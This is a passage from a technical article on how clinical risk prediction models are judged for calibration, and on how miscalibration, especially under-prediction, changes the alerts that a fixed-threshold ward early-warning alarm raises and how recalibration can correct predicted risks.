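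Comparing the ECE with the O:E ratio shows whether the model's errors run mostly in one direction. The women had 81 more tumors than the model predicted, or 0.090 per woman, which is almost the same as the ECE of 0.091. If the model had overpredicted risk for some groups and underpredicted it for others, those errors would have partly canceled in the O:E ratio but not in the ECE, and the ECE would have been clearly larger than 0.090. Nearly all of the error must therefore be underprediction, which is consistent with the plotted curve lying almost entirely above the diagonal.

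The miscalibration had little effect on the decision about surgery. Clinicians often use a risk threshold of 10% for more extensive surgery, and at that threshold the model already flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumors. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the predictions, the model's net benefit rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. But a doctor who quoted the uncorrected risks to patients would still have misled them.

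The guidance lists four essential items to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot (preferably smoothed rather than grouped), a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve (a plot of net benefit across thresholds), and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. It classes the O:E ratio, intercept, slope, ECE and ICI as acceptable but not essential, because each measures only part of calibration or doesn't show the direction of the error. For internal validation, it allows the slope alone in place of a calibration plot.

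### How a small ECE hides a serious fault

The under-predicting model from the table of shapes has odds three times too low, a somewhat larger error on the log-odds scale than that of ADNEX. This is how it performs on the example ward:

| Group | Patient-days | True risk | Predicted risk | Events | Expected events | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 0.5% | 0.17% | 40 | 13 | 0.3 |
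| Moderate | 1,500 | 4% | 1.4% | 60 | 21 | 2.6 |
| High | 400 | 15% | 5.6% | 60 | 22 | 9.4 |
| Very high | 100 | 40% | 18% | 40 | 18 | 21.8 |
| All | 10,000 | 2% | 0.74% | 200 | 74 | 1.3 |

The model predicts about 74 events and 200 occur, so the O:E ratio is 2.69. The intercept is +1.10 and the slope is 1. Either the O:E ratio or the intercept would alarm a careful reader, but the slope would not. The ECE is only 0.013, about a seventh of the value for ADNEX.

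The ECE is small because it averages over all patient-days, and on 80% of them the risk is so low that even a threefold error is only a third of a percentage point. The median error, E50, is also 0.3 points, and the 90th-percentile error, E90, is 2.6 points. Neither reflects the error in the high-risk group, where the predicted risk is off by 9.4 points and falls on the wrong side of the alert threshold.

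If a model under-predicts for everyone, its ECE cannot exceed the event rate, because the ECE is then the event rate minus the average predicted risk. On the example ward, a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an ECE of only 0.02. An ECE of 0.013 is therefore almost two thirds of the maximum for a model that under-predicts.

A simulation in the supplement to the guidance shows that ECE depends heavily on the event rate. About 30% of the simulated patients had the event. One model's log-odds were 1 too low, a slightly smaller error than the 1.10 on the example ward, but its ECE was 0.148, nearly 12 times the ward model's. The correct model had an average ECE of 0.033, purely because of chance variation in samples of 1,000 patients. This is also higher than the ward model's ECE, so a perfect model in one setting can have a worse ECE than a badly faulty model in another.

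Fixed cut-offs for "good" calibration are therefore unsafe. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, a Brazilian study, took an ECE below 0.05 to indicate high calibration accuracy and a Brier score below 0.15 to be excellent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. The zero-risk model on the example ward would meet both cut-offs, scoring 0.02 on each measure. These cut-offs may do less harm where the event is common, but they should not be used for a ward alarm.

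In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) describe a student research prototype that checks chest X-rays for 14 findings, most of them rare. The model had an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.0453, which would look strong in most papers. But a model that ignored the image and always predicted each finding's average frequency would have had a Brier score of 0.0472, only slightly worse. At a threshold of 50%, the prototype also never flagged 11 of the 14 findings. This is weaker evidence of a problem than the small difference in Brier scores, because even a perfectly calibrated model may seldom give a rare finding a risk above 50%.

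Nagarajan and Venkatapathy recommend making that comparison for calibration measures in general. It works for the Brier score but doesn't help with the ECE. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that a constant prediction at the event rate has an ECE of 0. For a rare event, printing the O:E ratio beside the ECE, or dividing the ECE by the event rate, is more useful. The division gives 0.63 on the example ward, which is much harder to overlook.

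### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Many clinical papers support a claim of good calibration with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The test splits patients into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and adds up a penalty for each group:

(observed events − expected events)² / (expected events × (1 − average predicted risk))

If the total is larger than chance would explain, the *P* value is small and the test rejects the model's calibration. If *P* is above 0.05, researchers often report that the model is well calibrated, as the Brazilian study did.

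The test result depends heavily on the number of patient-days. With all 10,000 patient-days and the four groups of the example ward, the under-predicting model has a total of about 230, and the test rejects it overwhelmingly. With 400 patient-days in the same proportions, the total would be about 9.2 and *P* about 0.06, so the model would pass even though it predicts three events and eight occur. With a million patient-days, a model whose predicted odds were only 5% too low would have a total of about 45 and fail badly. Its error would be too small to matter to a hospital, since a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to a true risk of 10.5%.

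Even when the test correctly rejects a model, the *P* value doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low, or by how much. Van Calster and colleagues recommended against the test in 2019 and called it outdated in later guidance.

### An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1

An intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 show only weak calibration, though they are often mistaken for proof of more. The model in the table whose curve crosses the diagonal several times has both, and its ECE of 0.006 is even smaller than the under-predicting model's. Only the curve would reveal its large error for the high group, and only if the smoother were flexible enough to follow that error.

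*Development of a short-term prognostic model for hepatitis B-related acute-on-chronic liver failure* reports a slope of 1.000 and an intercept of 0.000 in its training patients, values that logistic regression always produces on its own training data. But it reports exactly the same values in a separate validation cohort and cites them, along with a Hosmer–Lemeshow *P* value of 0.52, as confirmation of excellent calibration. A match to three decimal places in new patients would be an extraordinary coincidence. More likely, the researchers refitted or recalibrated the model on the validation cohort before measuring it, in which case these values don't show how well the original model was calibrated for new patients.

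The same caution applies to any single index. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* notes that poorly calibrated models can have low values on the estimated calibration index, which averages squared rather than absolute errors. It concludes that researchers still have to draw the graph.

### Getting the sign right

Even specialists sometimes confuse what slopes above and below 1 mean. The main text of the guidance correctly links a slope below 1 to predictions that are too extreme, but a table in the supplement to its preprint reverses this. The psychiatric-emergency study reports a slope of 1.36 and describes its model as somewhat overconfident at higher probabilities, but a slope above 1 indicates predictions that are too close together. A reader who is unsure can work out the direction from the correction. Multiplying log-odds by 0.6 brings patients' predictions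 closer together, so a model that needs this correction must have spread them too far apart.

By the usual convention, a negative intercept means that the model over-predicts risk. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, for example, interprets a mean intercept of −2.65 as over-prediction. Of the two 2026 papers that seem to follow the opposite convention, only one is wrong.

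In *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026) compared five early-warning scores with the judgment of triage nurses in 361,927 visits to a hospital in Rome. They state that a positive calibration-in-the-large means over-prediction, which is correct for the quantity they calculated, the average predicted risk minus the observed event rate. Papers also use the same name for a different quantity, an intercept on the log-odds scale.

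Their results were close to zero for every score, but this is weak evidence of calibration for other reasons. Only 1.17% of the patients died or entered intensive care within 24 hours, so even a model that predicted no events would have had an error of only −0.0117. The researchers also appear to have converted each score into a probability by fitting a logistic regression to the same patients they used for testing. This would make the average prediction correct and the slope 1 even for a poor score.

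The other paper, *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, does contain an error. Pazaras, Siargkas and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 160 pregnant women in Greece, 23 of whom (14.4%) developed diabetes. They report an intercept of −1.83, interpret it as systematic underestimation of risk, and say the average predicted risk was well below the observed rate.

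Their other figures rule this out. At a threshold of 0.449, the model had a sensitivity of 78.3% and a specificity of 49.6%, so it flagged 18 women who developed diabetes and 69 who did not. These 87 of the 160 women each had a predicted risk of at least 44.9%. Even if all the others had a predicted risk of zero, the average predicted risk would be 24%, well above the observed 14.4%. The ECE of 0.341 is also too high for under-prediction alone, which could not have pushed it above 0.144.

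The model therefore predicted far too much diabetes, with odds about six times too high, which matches the usual reading of an intercept of −1.83. This is possibly because the software gave the two outcomes equal total weight during training. In the full study, 680 women did not develop diabetes and 117 did, so equal weighting would multiply the odds by about 5.8 and produce an intercept near −1.76. Pazaras and colleagues rightly warn against using the probabilities without recalibration, but anyone who followed their description would raise the predictions instead of lowering them.

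## What under-prediction does to an alarm with a fixed threshold

On the example ward, a model whose predicted odds are three times too low has an AUROC of 0.84, the same as a correct model. But at a threshold of 10% it raises only 100 alerts instead of 500. The argument that a hospital should care about this has four steps:

1. A threshold sets how many false alerts the hospital will accept for one true alert. At 10%, it accepts nine.
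2. The alarm works at that rate only if patients with a predicted risk of 10% really have a risk of 10%.
3. If the model under-predicts, those patients have a risk above 10%.
4. The alarm therefore has a higher threshold in practice than the one the hospital chose, and it stays quiet for some patients whom the hospital wanted staff to see.

### The threshold as an exchange rate

Suppose an alert does an amount of good *B* for a patient who is about to deteriorate, and an amount of harm *H* when the patient is not, mainly through lost staff time and needless tests. For a patient with risk *p*, the expected good is *p* × *B* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. At the threshold *t* the two are equal:

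*t* × *B* = (1 − *t*) × *H*, so *H*/*B* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A 10% threshold implies that a false alert does one ninth as much harm as a true alert does good. Net benefit uses this ratio to penalize false alerts. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, explain a 20% threshold as a doctor's willingness to do at most five biopsies to find one cancer.

The *p* in this derivation is the true risk, but the software has only the predicted risk. Van Calster and Vickers cite a result showing that, if true risk rises with predicted risk, a model is as useful as it can be at a given threshold when the predicted risk at that threshold is accurate.

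The argument is weakest where it assumes that hospitals choose a threshold by weighing false alerts against true ones, because many never do. Stanford's threshold of 65 on the Epic index is a point on a scale, and so is a NEWS2 score of 7. If a hospital never weighed that trade-off, under-prediction cannot have distorted its choice. Still, every threshold implies some number of false alerts accepted for each true one, and a hospital that has never calculated this number may be using an alarm it would reject if it did.

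When the calibration slope is 1, the size of the shift is easy to calculate:

odds of the real threshold = *k* × odds of the chosen threshold

Here *k* is the factor by which the predicted odds are too low. It equals *e* raised to the calibration intercept. If *k* is 3, an alarm set to fire at a predicted risk of 10% (odds of 1/9) fires at a real risk of 25% (odds of 1/3). The hospital agreed to accept up to nine false alerts for each true one, but the alarm fires only for patients whose real risk corresponds to three or fewer.

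### Alert counts on the example ward

This table applies a 10% threshold to the 10,000 patient-days on the example ward, which include 200 events.

| Predicted risks | Real threshold | Alerts | Events caught | Positive predictive value | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0.0056 |
| Odds 3 times too low | 25% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.0033 |
| Odds 10 times too low | 53% | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
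| Odds 3 times too high | 3.6% | 2,000 | 160 | 8% | −0.0044 |

When the predicted odds are three times too low, the 400 high-risk patient-days fall below the threshold and trigger no alerts. Staff are spared 340 false alerts but miss 60 events. If one true alert justifies nine false ones, avoiding 340 false alerts makes up for losing about 38 true ones, so the ward is worse off by the equivalent of 22 true alerts.

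Nurses on that ward would probably think the alarm was excellent, because it rarely interrupts them and two in five of its alerts are true, compared with one in five for the correct model. Over-prediction is much easier to notice, since staff who get 2,000 alerts will complain within days. To discover under-prediction, someone has to count the patients who deteriorated without an alert.

The numbers change in jumps because the example ward has only four levels of risk. The high group keeps its alerts until the predicted odds are about 1.6 times too low, and the very high group keeps them until the odds are 6 times too low. On a real ward, risks vary continuously, so even slight under-prediction moves some patients' predicted risk below the threshold. Patients whose true risk is just above 10% lose their alerts first. For them, an alert does about as much good as harm, so a small error does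 little harm. The harm per patient grows as the error does.

### The decision curve

A hospital may not be sure whether it would accept nine or nineteen false alerts for each true one. A decision curve lets readers look up the net benefit at the ratio they prefer. The plot normally includes reference lines for alerting on nobody and alerting on everybody. Alerting on everybody has a positive net benefit only at thresholds below the event rate.

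This table gives five points from the example ward's decision curves. Each value is net benefit multiplied by 10,000, which is the number of true alerts, with no false ones, that would give the same benefit.

| Threshold | Alert on everybody | Correct risks | Odds 3 times too low | Odds 10 times too low | Odds 3 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 171 | 171 | 154 | 154 | 171 |
| 1% | 101 | 141 | 141 | 96 | 101 |
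| 2% | 0 | 122 | 92 | 39 | 122 |
| 10% | −889 | 56 | 33 | 0 | −44 |
| 30% | −4,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 | −71 |

The correct model is never worse than either reference line. The under-predicting models do worse than alerting on everybody only in the first two rows, where the threshold is below the ward's event rate of 2%. At higher thresholds they lose value but never fall below 0. The over-predicting model falls below 0 at thresholds of 10% and 30%, where the ward would be better off with no alarm.

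A threshold as low as 0.3% makes sense only when the response takes very little effort. For example, a hospital might skip overnight vital-sign checks for patients whose predicted risk is below 0.3%, so that they can sleep. With correct risks, staff would still check every patient on the example ward. With odds three times too low, the low group has a predicted risk of 0.17%. Under-prediction is then worse than having no model, because staff would skip 8,000 checks, and 40 of those patients would deteriorate.

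### Why under-prediction usually ends in silence

The pattern in the table follows from the rule that net benefit is positive only when the positive predictive value is above the threshold. If a model under-predicts at every level of risk, any patient with a predicted risk of at least 10% has a true risk above 10%. The model's alerts therefore have a positive predictive value above the threshold, however few there are. At worst, the model produces no alerts and net benefit is 0.

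Over-prediction lacks this safeguard because the alerts include patients whose true risk is below the threshold. If there are enough of these patients, the positive predictive value also falls below the threshold. As over-prediction worsens, the net benefit approaches that of alerting on every patient.

Van Calster and Vickers explored the same question with simulated patients. Their model had a single predictor with a bell-shaped distribution, and patients who had the event had higher values on average. They varied the distance between the two groups to produce AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.998. For each combination of AUROC and event rate (1%, 20% or 70%), they simulated 500,000 patients so that chance would hardly affect the results. Because they knew both distributions, they could calculate each patient's true risk exactly.

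They then distorted the correct risks by shifting the calibration intercept to values between −2 and 2, which makes the predicted odds up to 7.4 times too high or too low. Separately, they set the calibration slope to values between 0.25 and 2 with the intercept at 0. Neither change affects the AUROC, so any loss of net benefit came from miscalibration alone.

| Error | Where the model could be harmful |
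|---|---|
| Under-prediction | Below the event rate (worse than alerting on everybody) |
| Over-prediction | Above the event rate (worse than alerting on nobody) |
| Predictions too extreme | On both sides of the event rate |
| Predictions too close together | Nowhere |

Miscalibration lowered net benefit overall, but by less when the model ranked patients well or when the threshold was close to the event rate. The harm in the table occurred only at some thresholds. Predictions that were too close together were never harmful, because such models under-predict risks above the event rate and over-predict risks below it. When the threshold is above the event rate, the patients they flag therefore have a true risk above the threshold, and when it is below the event rate, the patients they don't flag have a true risk below the threshold.

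The simulations also tested what happens when a hospital replaces a calibrated model with one that ranks patients better but is miscalibrated. In the main example, an extra marker raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79. The new model could still have a lower net benefit than the old one at thresholds above the event rate if it over-predicted, or below the event rate if it under-predicted. On the example ward, under-prediction can also cause this loss above the event rate, because an alarm that never fires has a net benefit of 0 and any older model with a positive net benefit at the 10% threshold would do better.

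These errors are artificial, mostly produced by changing one number at a time. Van Calster and Vickers consider it reasonable to expect the same results from irregular calibration curves, and the argument from positive predictive value supports this. That argument depends only on whether patients on the wrong side of the threshold get alerts, so it applies to a curve of any shape.

Ward thresholds usually lie above the event rate. The figures that Edelson and colleagues report for Yale New Haven imply that about 5% of NEWS scores of 5 or 6, the lowest that qualify a patient for urgent assessment, were followed by an event within 24 hours, compared with about 1.1% of all scores. An under-predicting model with a threshold above the event rate loses some or all of its potential benefit, but its alerts do not leave the ward worse off than having no alarm, as measured by net benefit.

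### Harm in real models

Van Calster and Vickers illustrate this pattern with a study that tested two prostate cancer models on patients referred for a biopsy, 40.7% of whom had cancer. The Sunnybrook model under-predicted risk at thresholds below that rate and was harmful at some of them. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial model over-predicted risk at thresholds above that rate and was harmful at some of those.

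Van Calster and Vickers's case study concerns men who have had chemotherapy for testicular cancer. The model predicts whether the remaining lymph nodes contain only benign tissue, in which case surgery brings no benefit. It was trained on 150 patients in Norway, and its predictions were too extreme (calibration slope 0.53) for 315 patients in Indiana. The model was harmful at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. Recalibration removed the harm, but it was tested on the same patients used to fit it, which makes any correction look better than it would on new ones.

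The best-known example of over-prediction is the heart-disease model mentioned earlier that selected nearly twice as many men as QRISK2. It was a version of the American Framingham equation adjusted by NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) tested both models on the general-practice records of about 2 million patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the adjusted Framingham model over-predicted men's ten-year risk by about 5 percentage points at all ages from 35 to 74.

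Doctors at the time treated people with a predicted risk of 20% or more as high-risk. These are the results per 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, of whom 54 had a cardiovascular event:

| Model and threshold | Men flagged | Events among them |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 at 20% | 110 | 18 |
| Framingham at 20% | 206 | 27 |
| QRISK2 at 15% | 191 | 27 |

With a 20% threshold, the Framingham equation flagged about as many men, and caught as many events, as QRISK2 did with a 15% threshold. Doctors who thought they were accepting four unnecessary treatments for each useful one were in effect accepting nearly six. At the 20% threshold, QRISK2's advantage in net benefit was equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 men without more unnecessary treatment. For women, the Framingham equation was no better at that threshold than using no model. Collins and Altman concluded that anyone who kept using the equation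 with a 20% threshold would need to recalibrate it.

Calibration does not explain the whole difference, because QRISK2 also ranked patients better. In Collins and Altman's tables, QRISK2's AUROC was 0.771 for men and 0.802 for women, while Framingham's was 0.750 for men and 0.776 for women. Van Calster and colleagues gave QRISK2's figure for men and Framingham's for women, which makes Framingham look slightly better. NICE's 2023 guideline recommends a later version, QRISK3, according to *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*.

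*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, a Norwegian study, gives a cleaner test because it changed a model's calibration without changing how the model ranked people. It applied a different Framingham model, for high blood pressure, to participants in the HUNT health survey. The model ranked people about as well as newly developed ones did, but it over-predicted risk, and its net benefit was negative at higher thresholds. After a simple recalibration, its decision curve was close to that of the best new model.

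In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) measured how common such harm is by testing 104 published models on patients from past clinical trials, for a total of 158 validations. Of these models, 23 were for acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina), and the rest predicted outcomes in heart failure or the onset of cardiovascular disease in healthy people. The median calibration slope was 0.77 when the trial's patients closely resembled those used to develop the model, and 0.59 when they did not, so predictions were generally too extreme.

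In 91% of cases, the model was harmful at some threshold between half and twice the event rate. This is a low bar for harm, since a small dip below a reference line at a single threshold is enough. Updating the models to fit the trial patients greatly reduced the risk, even when the researchers changed only the intercept, but as in the testicular cancer study, they measured the improvement on the same patients they used for the update. The findings still suggest that a published model is unsafe to use unchanged, particularly when the threshold is far from the average risk, as Gulati and colleagues note. Most ward alarms have such a threshold.

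Hospitals often cannot make this check from published results because many studies of machine-learning models report no decision curve. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of models for cardiac surgery, found that these curves were still uncommon in that field.

### What net benefit leaves out

A silent alarm's net benefit is calculated as 0 by assuming that staff work as they would without an alarm. But nurses who believe that software is monitoring their patients may check less often or wait for an alert before calling a doctor. If this led staff on the example ward to overlook 10 events that they would otherwise have noticed, the loss would be equivalent to 10 true alerts, and the true net benefit would be −0.001.

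Edelson and colleagues warn that tools which miss deterioration may give staff "a false sense of security", but their study did not measure this effect. No published study seems to have tested directly whether staff become less watchful when an early-warning system does not alert. The nearest evidence they cite is a randomized experiment with written patient cases, in which clinicians were likely to follow an AI system's advice even when it was biased. Following biased advice is different from relaxing because no alert has appeared, so the size of any reassurance effect on a ward is unknown. Any such effect would make under-prediction more harmful than the decision curve implies.

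Net benefit also assumes that staff can respond to every alert. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) proposes a "realized net benefit" that accounts for limited capacity. Its example is a model for intensive care admission in a hospital with only three free beds, where a correctly flagged patient may still not get a bed.

Limited capacity can make under-prediction harmless. Suppose the response team on the example ward can make only 100 visits over the 10,000 patient-days. With correct risks, the team gets 500 alerts. If it visits the patients at highest risk first, it catches 40 events, the same number as with odds three times too low. If it can't rank the alerts by risk and picks 100 at random, it catches about 20. In that case, the team would catch twice as many events with the under-predicting alarm, which sends alerts only for patients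 at very high risk. But this is luck, and a hospital that knows its capacity can get the same result deliberately by raising the threshold.

The formula also counts every true alert equally, whether it comes ten minutes before a transfer the doctor has already arranged or gives the team half a day to act. In the Yale New Haven data, the median time from first alert to event was 11 hours for eCART at its higher threshold and 1 hour for the Epic index. Edelson and colleagues note that nobody knows how often these scores identify a patient whom staff were not already worried about.

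### The objection that an alarm only needs a ranking

If a model ranks patients correctly, a hospital can get the alerts it wants by moving the threshold, even if the model's scores are not probabilities. On the example ward, the model with odds three times too low gives the same 500 alerts as the correct model if the hospital lowers the threshold from 10% to 3.6%. The hospital could find a suitable threshold without knowing that the odds are wrong, by checking past records for one that produces about 500 alerts or an acceptable positive predictive value.

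In the Yale New Haven comparison, Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays without reporting calibration for any of them. Because the scales differ, they used NEWS as a common standard. For moderate-risk alerts, they chose the threshold on each scale with the sensitivity closest to that of a NEWS score of 5. For high-risk alerts, they matched the specificity of a NEWS score of 7 (among scores not followed by an event, the share that raise no alert).

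The table gives three of the six scores. The last column shows net benefit per 10,000 scores, calculated from the published percentages at a rate of nine false alerts to one true alert.

| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Stays with an alert | Net true alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART 94 (moderate) | 52.2% | 17.3% | 73,761 | 27 |
| NEWS 5 (moderate) | 51.5% | 9.5% | 115,301 | −3 |
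| Epic index 41 (moderate) | 50.7% | 6.3% | 121,471 | −37 |
| eCART 97 (high) | 42.5% | 23.3% | 46,682 | 30 |
| NEWS 7 (high) | 31.5% | 19.1% | 51,491 | 18 |
| Epic index 54 (high) | 24.2% | 14.5% | 37,996 | 9 |

Of more than 14,000 deteriorating patients, eCART would have caught 66 fewer than NEWS at the moderate threshold, but it would have alerted on 41,540 fewer patients. NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, did better than the Epic index at both thresholds. Two of the researchers receive royalties from eCART's patent, and one of them also has a stake in the company AgileMD, so an independent comparison would be useful. That conflict of interest is less likely to have affected the comparison between NEWS and the Epic index.

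A hospital can learn a lot from this table without using predicted probabilities. It can even calculate net benefit for a score like NEWS if it states its own exchange rate. The small negative value for a NEWS score of 5 does not rule out that threshold, because an urgent assessment by a ward doctor takes fewer resources than a visit from the emergency team. At an exchange rate of 19 to 1, the value would be about 28.

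Matching the thresholds also removes the effect of calibration, so the remaining differences come from ranking. At the high-risk level, replacing eCART with the Epic index would reduce net benefit by about 70%. On the example ward, odds three times too low reduced it by 40%. The two settings are not strictly comparable, but a hospital that chose the better-calibrated of two models and ignored which one ranked patients better could easily lose more net benefit from poor ranking than it gained from good calibration. That loss would also be harder to undo, because adjusting the threshold or the probabilities cannot improve a ranking.

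### What a ranking cannot do

Choosing a threshold by positive predictive value can mislead, because the average patient who triggers an alert is at much higher risk than one who only just does. Suppose the example ward will accept nine false alerts for each true one, and lowers its threshold until the positive predictive value of all alerts is 10%. It could then add about 833 alerts for patients in the moderate group, whose true risk is only 4%. Those alerts would catch 33 events but reduce the alarm's net benefit to zero.

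The threshold is right when patients who only just trigger an alert have a 10% risk. To find it, the hospital must count how often events occur among patients with scores close to the threshold, which is a calibration check at one point on the scale. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) also focus on this part of the scale, but they correct the predictions instead of moving the threshold, using a method that prioritizes accuracy around it. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much of the scale a hospital needs to check.

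Calibrating the model only at the alarm's threshold is not enough if staff can see the predicted risk. A doctor who reads 5.6% beside the name of a patient with a true risk of 15% may decide against a blood test, or tell the family that deterioration is unlikely. Lowering the alarm's threshold to 3.6% would alert the doctor to this patient but leave the misleading number on the screen. Hospitals can avoid this by hiding the number or displaying a rank or color instead.

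Graded responses also need more than one accurate point. Suppose the example ward orders hourly observations at a predicted risk of 3%, a doctor's assessment at 10% and an emergency team at 30%. This is what happens when the odds are three times too low:

| Group | True risk | Response with correct risks | Predicted risk | Response with odds 3 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | None | 0.17% | None |
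| Moderate | 4% | Hourly observations | 1.4% | None |
| High | 15% | Doctor's assessment | 5.6% | Hourly observations |
| Very high | 40% | Emergency team | 18% | Doctor's assessment |

Every patient above the lowest group gets one level of care less than the hospital intended, and the emergency team is never called. The hospital can fix this with three new thresholds (about 1%, 3.6% and 12.5%), but finding them from its own data takes most of the work of recalibrating the model. Setting response levels without probabilities is workable, as NEWS2 does with its score, but the NEWS2 levels rest on clinical judgment and years of use rather than on a stated exchange rate.

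A threshold chosen at one hospital may also perform differently at another. At a score of 97, eCART had a positive predictive value of 14.2% in its developers' test at new hospitals and 23.3% at Yale New Haven. Part of that gap may be due to method, since Edelson and colleagues sampled one score per stay. They also calculate that Stanford's threshold of 65 on the Epic index would have caught 30% of the events in their data.

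Even within the Yale New Haven group, the share of stays with a transfer from a ward to intensive care ranged from 1.3% at one campus to 5.5% at another. Suppose that eCART had the same sensitivity and specificity at both, and that events per score varied in proportion to transfers. A threshold of 97 would then have a positive predictive value of about 10% at the first campus and 31% at the second. Using probabilities does not automatically solve this problem, since a model can be calibrated at one hospital and not at the next. But the second hospital can check whether about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% deteriorate, while a score of 97 gives it no expected rate to check.

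Setting alerts by volume has a related weakness, because a hospital that always alerts on the top 5% of scores will get 500 alerts per 10,000 patient-days however many patients are at high risk. Suppose a bad flu season doubles the high and very high groups on the example ward, to 800 and 200 patient-days. The rule would cover all of the very high group but only 300 of the 800 high-risk patient-days. The other 500 would include 75 events with no alert, even though each of those patients is above the 10% threshold. A fixed threshold on a calibrated model would raise 1,000 alerts. If the hospital could not respond to that many, the top 5% might be all it could use, but the rise in alerts would at least show managers that the ward needed more staff.

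A hospital can use a badly calibrated model, or a score that was never a probability, and lose nothing if it has one alarm and one response, its staff do not see the predicted risk, and it has set the threshold using local outcomes. Calibration does matter if the hospital takes a 10% threshold from the developers' paper and switches the alarm on before counting any outcomes of its own.

Counting outcomes near the threshold takes less data than checking calibration across the whole scale. On the example ward, the high group has 60 events in 400 patient-days. If those patient-days are independent, the group's true risk is probably between 12% and 19%, so the hospital can be fairly confident that these patients belong above a threshold of 10%, whatever risk the model predicts for them.

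## How predicted risks are corrected

Recalibration corrects predicted risks by changing how a model's output is converted to a probability, so that the probabilities fit observed event frequencies. Lowering the alert threshold can restore the alerts that an under-predicting model fails to raise, but the risk shown to the doctor is still too low.

The smallest correction adds the same number to every patient's log-odds, and the largest re-estimates the whole model. In this table, *L* is the log-odds of the original predicted risk, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the model's inputs.

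| Correction | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | *α* + *L* | 1 | None |
| New intercept and slope | *a* + *b* × *L* | 2 | None, if *b* is above 0 |
| Flexible curve | *f*(*L*) | Several | Can create ties or small changes |
| Full refit | *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … | One per input, plus one | Can improve or worsen it |

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers that offer such guidance. The consensus was to start from an existing model that ranks patients reasonably well, because building a new one discards the findings of earlier studies and often relies on too little data.

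### A new intercept

To find *α*, an analyst fits the same logistic regression used to measure the calibration intercept. The fitted value makes the corrected risks add up to the number of observed events.

The under-predicting model on the example ward has a calibration intercept of 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. Adding 1.10 to each patient's predicted log-odds triples the predicted odds. Predicted risks of 0.17%, 1.4%, 5.6% and 18% become the correct values of 0.5%, 4%, 15% and 40%, which restores the alerts for the 400 high-risk patient-days.

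Multiplying the risks by the O:E ratio of 2.69 instead also gives a total of 200 events, but it puts the very high group at 49% when the true risk is 40%. It would also turn a predicted risk of 40% into 108%.

Estimating a new intercept takes little data. If the patient-days are independent, the ward's 200 events give a 95% interval for *α* of about ±0.15, so the corrected odds should be within about 16% of the right value. With only 20 events, from 1,000 patient-days, the interval is about ±0.47 and the odds could be wrong by a factor of 1.6, which is still much better than a factor of 3.

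The correction does not change the predictions of a model whose errors cancel out, such as the "too extreme" model described earlier, because its *α* is 0.

### Correcting for a changed event rate

A hospital that has not yet collected outcomes can sometimes calculate the new intercept from two event rates:

*α* = log-odds of the new event rate − log-odds of the old event rate

If the event rate was 1% where the developers built the model and is 3% at the hospital, *α* is −3.48 − (−4.60), or 1.12. A predicted risk of 10% then becomes 25%.

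The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, which splits a patient's odds into two parts:

odds of the event for a patient with inputs *x* = odds of the event overall × P(*x*, given an event) / P(*x*, given no event)

The correction adjusts only for a change in the proportion of patients who deteriorate. It therefore assumes that the mix of vital signs, ages and blood results is the same as before, both among patients who deteriorate and among those who stay well.

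On a real ward this assumption often fails. In the flu season from the earlier example, the high and very high groups double in size and the low group shrinks, which raises the event rate from 2% to about 3%. But a patient with given vital signs is at the same risk as before, so a model that was correct is still correct, and it already predicts more events because the patients are sicker. The formula would add another 0.41 to everyone's log-odds, which would raise the high group's predicted risk from a correct 15% to 21%.

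A hospital needs to know why its event rate is different. If the reason is one of the model's inputs, such as age, the predictions already account for it. Otherwise, the formula is a reasonable first guess until the hospital has outcomes to check it against.

### Models trained on balanced data

The assumption does hold when the developers changed the event rate by sampling at random, and separately, from patients with the event and patients without it. On the example ward, a model that never predicts an event is right 98% of the time. To avoid training such a model, many developers balance the training data so that half of the patients have the event. They can discard patients without the event at random (undersampling), copy patients with the event (oversampling), or invent new patients whose values lie between those of real ones (SMOTE). Giving extra weight to patients with the event has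 much the same effect as copying them.

A model trained this way predicts risk as if half of all patients deteriorate. The log-odds of 50% are 0, so a hospital with an event rate of 2% can correct the model by adding the log-odds of 2%, −3.89, to the log-odds of each prediction. A prediction of 90% becomes 15.5%, and a prediction of 50% becomes 2%. If the hospital uses the uncorrected output, an alarm meant for a 10% risk should sound only when the output reaches 84%.

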